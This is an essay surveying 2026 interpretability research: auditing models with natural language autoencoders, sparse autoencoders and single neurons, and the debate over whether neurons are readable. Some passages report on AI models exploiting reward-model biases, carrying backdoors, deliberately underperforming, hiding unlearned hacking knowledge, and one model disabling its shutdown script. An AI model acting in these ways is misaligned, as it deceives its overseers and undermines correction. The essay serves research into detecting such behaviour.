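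Readers can check a description's claims about the text, but they can't directly check its claims about what the model was thinking. The researchers especially wanted to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. They couldn't verify this, so they checked whether the descriptions mentioned such suspicion where one would expect it. The descriptions mentioned it for 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests, and for more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 actual tests. This supports the method overall but doesn't confirm any single description. Readers may also find a fluent sentence easier to believe than a list of examples.

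Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-audited the model that pleases reward models. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the original audit, and they varied which tools it had. A report counted as a success if it established that the audited model knew its habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, ran the NLA on the answer, and read descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. An SAE trained at the same layer gave no reliable benefit. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

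The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the first-stage text, where searching already worked well. It didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's individual habits.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that sentences are generally better than features. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so in effect it had already been trained on the fake Oxford study. The SAE had not, and Bricken's agents had already failed with that kind of SAE.

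The researchers also knew where to look, and trained both tools at a layer where earlier Anthropic research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer would probably have missed the secret. Trying several layers is possible but takes a lot of computation, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

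### Auditing with single neurons

An auditor can also use the model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) do in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons need no extra training, so there is no risk of training on a badly chosen set of documents. A Claude agent or a simple search selects neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and a readout of what each one adds to the model's output.

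Shone and Dunlap audit a fine-tuned model by comparing each of its neurons with the same neuron in the original model. They tried this on models with backdoors (behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off), on models with emergent misalignment, and on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. They report that neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviours. They also find that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which should make descriptions of the original model's neurons useful for auditing the new one.

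The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though generally better than keyword search. Their lower accuracy matters less to an auditor, who mainly needs ideas about what to look for. However, comparing the fine-tuned model with the original requires an original without the bad behaviour. A company that fine-tunes a model has one unless the behaviour comes from the original training.

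### Planted secrets and natural ones

Researchers planted the secrets in all these audits, often with a short period of narrow training, which may leave an unusually clear trace. Julian Minder and colleagues found that such training changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents, and that an agent could infer the subject of the training by comparing activations from before and after it. Unwanted behaviour that emerges from months of ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find.

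Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one problem that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached its first plausible clue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language, and later found such examples.

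The researchers say it is hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation, which is a good argument for reading without a set question. But the strange behaviour was already visible, and nobody tested whether colleagues without an NLA would have had the same idea. They might have, because an English prompt with a Russian answer looks rather like a translation mistake.

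The prompting tools that did best on AuditBench could also lose ground to tools that read activations if models keep doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will then catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In an audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

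There is much less evidence about human investigators than about agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 50% to 75%, researchers would need about 55 teams with a tool and 55 without, none of whom knew the hidden behaviour in advance. Nobody is likely to organise that, so most of the evidence will probably come from agents. Tests with agents can show whether a tool's output is useful, but not whether using the tool improves a person's understanding of models.

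### What people can still get from browsing

Agents can already do much of the reading. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) uses agents to write descriptions of neurons, and Cammarata wants to test explanations with experiments "at agentic scale" (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). A thousand agents taking ten seconds a page could read everything on Neuronpedia in six days, so opening random pages is a poor way for a person to search for a hidden behaviour.

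People still have to notice when a tool's output is rubbish. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their SAE tool too long and noisy for agents, so they had to build several stages of filtering. People also have to judge the agents' work. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study, two of the researchers graded 22 audit reports by hand and adjusted the automatic grader until it agreed with them. Someone who had never looked inside a model would find it harder to tell a careful report from the kind that Rosu and Wang's badly rewarded auditors produced.

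A researcher who only reads agents' reports learns the answers but doesn't practise finding them. Audits could provide that practice, because Sheshadri and colleagues have released the software they used to make their models. A colleague could use it to give a model a new hidden behaviour. The researcher could then spend an afternoon exploring the model's features and write down a guess and how confident they are in it before learning the answer.

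## The dispute over reading individual neurons

Researchers built feature dictionaries because they had concluded that most single neurons were unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in a 26,000-word essay that this conclusion was largely a mistake. After months of studying neurons and circuits (groups of connected neurons that do a job together) in image and language models, he now thinks that most neurons are understandable and that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. He calls this a working hypothesis. By the end of November, three groups had published measurements that bear on it.

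### The car among the dogs

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah were tracing connections in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. They found a car feature whose signal seemed to spread, one layer later, over neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They interpreted this as a kind of storage, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and a network short of neurons could store the car feature in the dog neurons and recover it later. Their 2020 article *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce superposition.

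To recover the car, the network would need a later neuron that reads the combination. Suppose two dog neurons respond to different breeds, both also respond to cars, and each outputs 1 when active. A later neuron could then compute

ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1)

This gives 1 for a car, which activates both dog neurons, and 0 for either breed alone. If the network was storing the car, a later layer should contain something like this. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination" and that the circuit was ordinary generalization. It was the only such circuit he and Olah published and the only one he ever saw, and he doesn't know of anyone who has published a second.

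He also reinterprets the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, he thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

This history offers some evidence for both sides of the argument about browsing. Two skilled researchers looked closely at a network, saw a striking pattern and proposed an explanation that lasted seven years. Leavitt and Morcos were warning against building intuition from single examples the same year it was published. But one of the two who proposed the explanation now says it was wrong, and he changed his mind by going back to look at more neurons.

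I think what he looked for the second time matters more than how much he looked. The storage story predicts that something reads the combination. The researchers already had the network's weights in 2019, so they could have tested that prediction then and seen it fail, as it did later. The pattern they saw may well have passed Olah and Jermyn's test for a signal of structure, but that test doesn't show what a structure is for.

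The new readings need the same testing, because a V shape is also an explanation that fits the pictures. Someone could write down which of bare Vs, cats in profile and cars with rounded fronts should activate the neuron, then test the neuron on all three.

Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. He then made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, and says that 99% to 100% of that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions he found coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, those versions should have been full of strange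 mixtures. Because these results could have gone against him, they are stronger evidence than a new reading of an old circuit, though they still rely on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

The case against reading neurons in language models also has support beyond the dogs, including the median score of 0 that Jermyn gave to neurons in the small model. In a 2023 project that Cammarata himself started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Losing the car circuit doesn't explain those results. To explain them, Cammarata points to better tools and newer models.

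### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles do a single main job, though many of these also do a few minor, related ones. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many recent language models compute

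a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Here g and u are two different weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and g works as a gate. If g is 3, the gate is open and SiLU(g) is about 2.9, so u = 2 gives an activation of about 5.7 and u = −2 gives about −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and u = 2 gives only −0.3. The neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation. It adds its activation times a fixed direction to the model's running state, so positive and negative activations push later layers in opposite directions.

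Counting poles is reasonable given this design, but it gives better numbers than counting neurons would. A neuron with one function at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons (0.9²) are clean at both poles, and some of those have two unrelated functions.

The estimate also depends on how far down the list of activations a reader goes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It seems to have one function if a reader looks only at the strongest examples, but the weaker ones reveal offshoots of that function, or perhaps several functions. Among the neurons Cammarata has examined more closely, the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97% when he considers only strong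 activations, though he says these samples are small. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but he put one back because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as one thing. Cammarata says that most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

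This idea is an alternative to superposition because it treats a neuron's responses as related, rather than as unrelated responses packed together to save space. Researchers can test it by examining saved copies of a model from different points in training to see whether each new response extends an old one. Without that check, the idea can be made to fit almost any set of responses, because a clever reader can find a link between almost any two things. The annotators in the BERT study found patterns even in randomly chosen directions.

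A blind control would show how serious this is. Researchers could make fake neurons by mixing the examples of two unrelated real ones, shuffle them in with the real neurons, and have raters judge them all. Let p be the true share of clean poles, and suppose raters accept every clean pole and also a share r of the mixtures. Then

0.9 = p + r(1 − p)

If raters accept 30% of the mixtures, p is about 86%, but if they accept 80%, p is only 50%. The 90% estimate is therefore roughly right if raters are somewhat generous, but much too high if they find a theme in nearly everything.

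### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire's November 10 paper, by Tigges and colleagues including Cammarata, offers more systematic evidence. The researchers asked whether neurons are sparse, whether short descriptions can cover what they do, and whether those descriptions predict when they fire.

The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every pass through the model, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's average loss by 2.9%.

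This test bears on Cammarata's decision to trust strong activations and worry less about weak ones. If the model barely relies on the weak ones, it matters less that they are hard to describe. A 2.9% rise in loss is fairly small. If the loss started at 2, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the right next token about 6% less probability.

But an average can hide large increases in loss on a few tokens. If all of that extra loss fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on each of them would rise by 5.8, and the probability the model gives the right token would fall by a factor of about 330. Those tokens could be the difficult steps of a proof or the rare behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

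Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This comes closest to testing the 90% claim, but "most" is weaker than 90%, and a mode is defined by the neuron's role in circuits, not by whether the texts that activate it share a subject. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

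### How well the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text.

As with SAE features, testing on random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad. If the Colorado neuron were described as "the American West", the judge would do nearly as well, erring only on passages about Utah or Wyoming. Rarity also matters when a description is used as a detector. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 4,950, so only 16% of its flags are right.

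The simulation test is harder. The researchers switched off a neuron, then put back the values that the judge predicted for each token from the description. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair. If the best possible simulation could repair 80% of the damage, for example, theirs repaired about 58%.

This is roughly the kind of test Leo Gao asked for when he defended ambitious interpretability, since a vague description isn't enough to produce the right numbers. But it still falls far short of replacing a model with its explanations. When researchers simulate one neuron, all the others work normally. If they simulated thousands at once, each would receive slightly wrong inputs from the rest, and the errors could build up.

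In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. I find this result the most convincing, because a description that fitted the known examples by luck would be very unlikely to lead anyone to a stronger one. But the test can't reveal whether a neuron also responds to something the description left out, because the agents write text based on the description.

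The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire were discussing a possible acquisition or partnership. The talks make checks from outside Goodfire more valuable, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

### What a neuron adds to the output

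One outside check came from Anthropic's fellows programme on November 23. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". On an ordinary dashboard it looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so a page that listed only the highest positive values would show the wrong passages.

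Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is relevant to Cammarata's claim that networks don't pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. If a neuron held unrelated concepts in superposition, such as Korean text and citations, we would expect it to push towards both whenever it fired, unless other neurons cancelled the unwanted part.

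The 1% counts individual occasions, so it doesn't estimate how many neurons have more than one job. The John neuron adds one concept on each occasion, but researchers would count two jobs for it if they sorted neurons by input and one if they sorted by output. Neither count is wrong, so two careful surveys of the same model could report quite different shares of neurons with only one job.

The researchers also addressed two other objections to interpreting individual neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a description of what a neuron adds doesn't apply only at its own layer. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to the fact. This supports the view that neurons are legible, but it also confirms that no single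 neuron holds the model's knowledge of a fact.

Evidence for reading individual neurons had been building before the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour. This weakens one practical reason for training a dictionary, which was to get shorter explanations.

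Dictionaries are still more readable than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that learned features score higher than individual neurons on standard interpretability tests. Transcoders score higher still. A transcoder is a wider, sparser network trained to replace a layer of neurons, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations. But according to the paper's subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so part of the apparent improvement over neurons may come from the neurons themselves, and people browsing feature dashboards may sometimes have been reading neurons without knowing it.

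### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire measured sparsity in only one model. The forum group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it.

In all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, the share fell as the models got larger. The number of neurons needed still rose, because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total grew 36-fold.

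| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

At a minute per neuron, a person would need about 233 hours to read every neuron the smallest Gemma model uses on a single token, and about 199 days without sleep for the largest. These numbers are less discouraging if AI agents do the reading, which they could. In every model family, the number of neurons also grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

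The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2% figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left untouched a shared expert that handles every token. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%. The model is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure implies.

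Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only computer code to an expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed.

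None of this shows that neurons are hard to interpret, so the study does not fully support its title. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had one clear function. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly, which nobody outside Goodfire has done yet.

### The critics

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports reactions to the essay that MIT Technology Review collected in October. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update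 to the big picture.

Potts's first point was fair in October, because the essay relied heavily on one person's judgement. It is less fair now, because descriptions that predict activations are more than a hunch. His second point is harder to answer. The new results make the starting material easier to read, but they don't yet show that the hard questions about a model's behaviour have become easier.

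Hilton's 0.01% is presumably a rough judgement rather than a measurement, and both it and Cammarata's 90% could be right. The table implies that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, there would still be more than 800 billion pairs that might interact. Most pairs surely don't matter, but nobody could tell from the labels alone which ones do. Cammarata has conceded some of this, saying that people had taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

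Nanda's reaction follows from the view that Google DeepMind set out in 2025. Someone who had given up on full reverse-engineering only because neurons were unreadable should now reconsider. But his team also wanted evidence that reading a model's internals helps with practical problems, and the neuron results provide only a little of that so far. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help auditors and steer a model about as well as trained methods do. They also used neurons to help show that most methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. That finding would be useful to a company deciding whether to release such a model, regardless of its view on superposition.

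Another objection is that descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, jailbreaks, or a puzzle whose rule the model has to pick up from the prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers took up interpretability largely to anticipate what models do in unfamiliar situations. Goodfire's agents did go beyond known text when they wrote passages that set new records, but they wrote those passages to fit the descriptions, while safety researchers worry about inputs that fit no description anyone has written.

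### From readable neurons to a model people understand

Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding by whether researchers can predict what the model will do. Predicting that the John neuron will fire on a question about the fourth Gospel is a step towards this. But it doesn't tell a researcher whether the model will answer "John", because many other neurons also affect the answer and some may make "John" less likely.

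testingthewaters suggests a simple baseline, which is whether an explanation predicts more than the prompt does. Most people who read a question about the fourth Gospel would guess that the model will write "John", without looking at any neurons. Neuron descriptions would show their value in cases where the prompt misleads, such as the model that disabled its shutdown script and turned out to be confused about its instructions. There, reading the model's written reasoning was enough.

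A fair experiment would use behaviours that surprise people who see only the prompt and the model's written reasoning. One group would get only the prompt and reasoning, and a second would also get descriptions of the most active neurons. A third could get SAE features instead of neuron descriptions, to separate the value of neurons from the value of any extra information. Each group would predict how the model's answer changes when someone edits a line of the prompt or switches off part of the network. If the second group did no better than the first, even a correct 90% estimate would mainly be a fact about neurons, and researchers would still have to work out how to use it to predict what the model will do.
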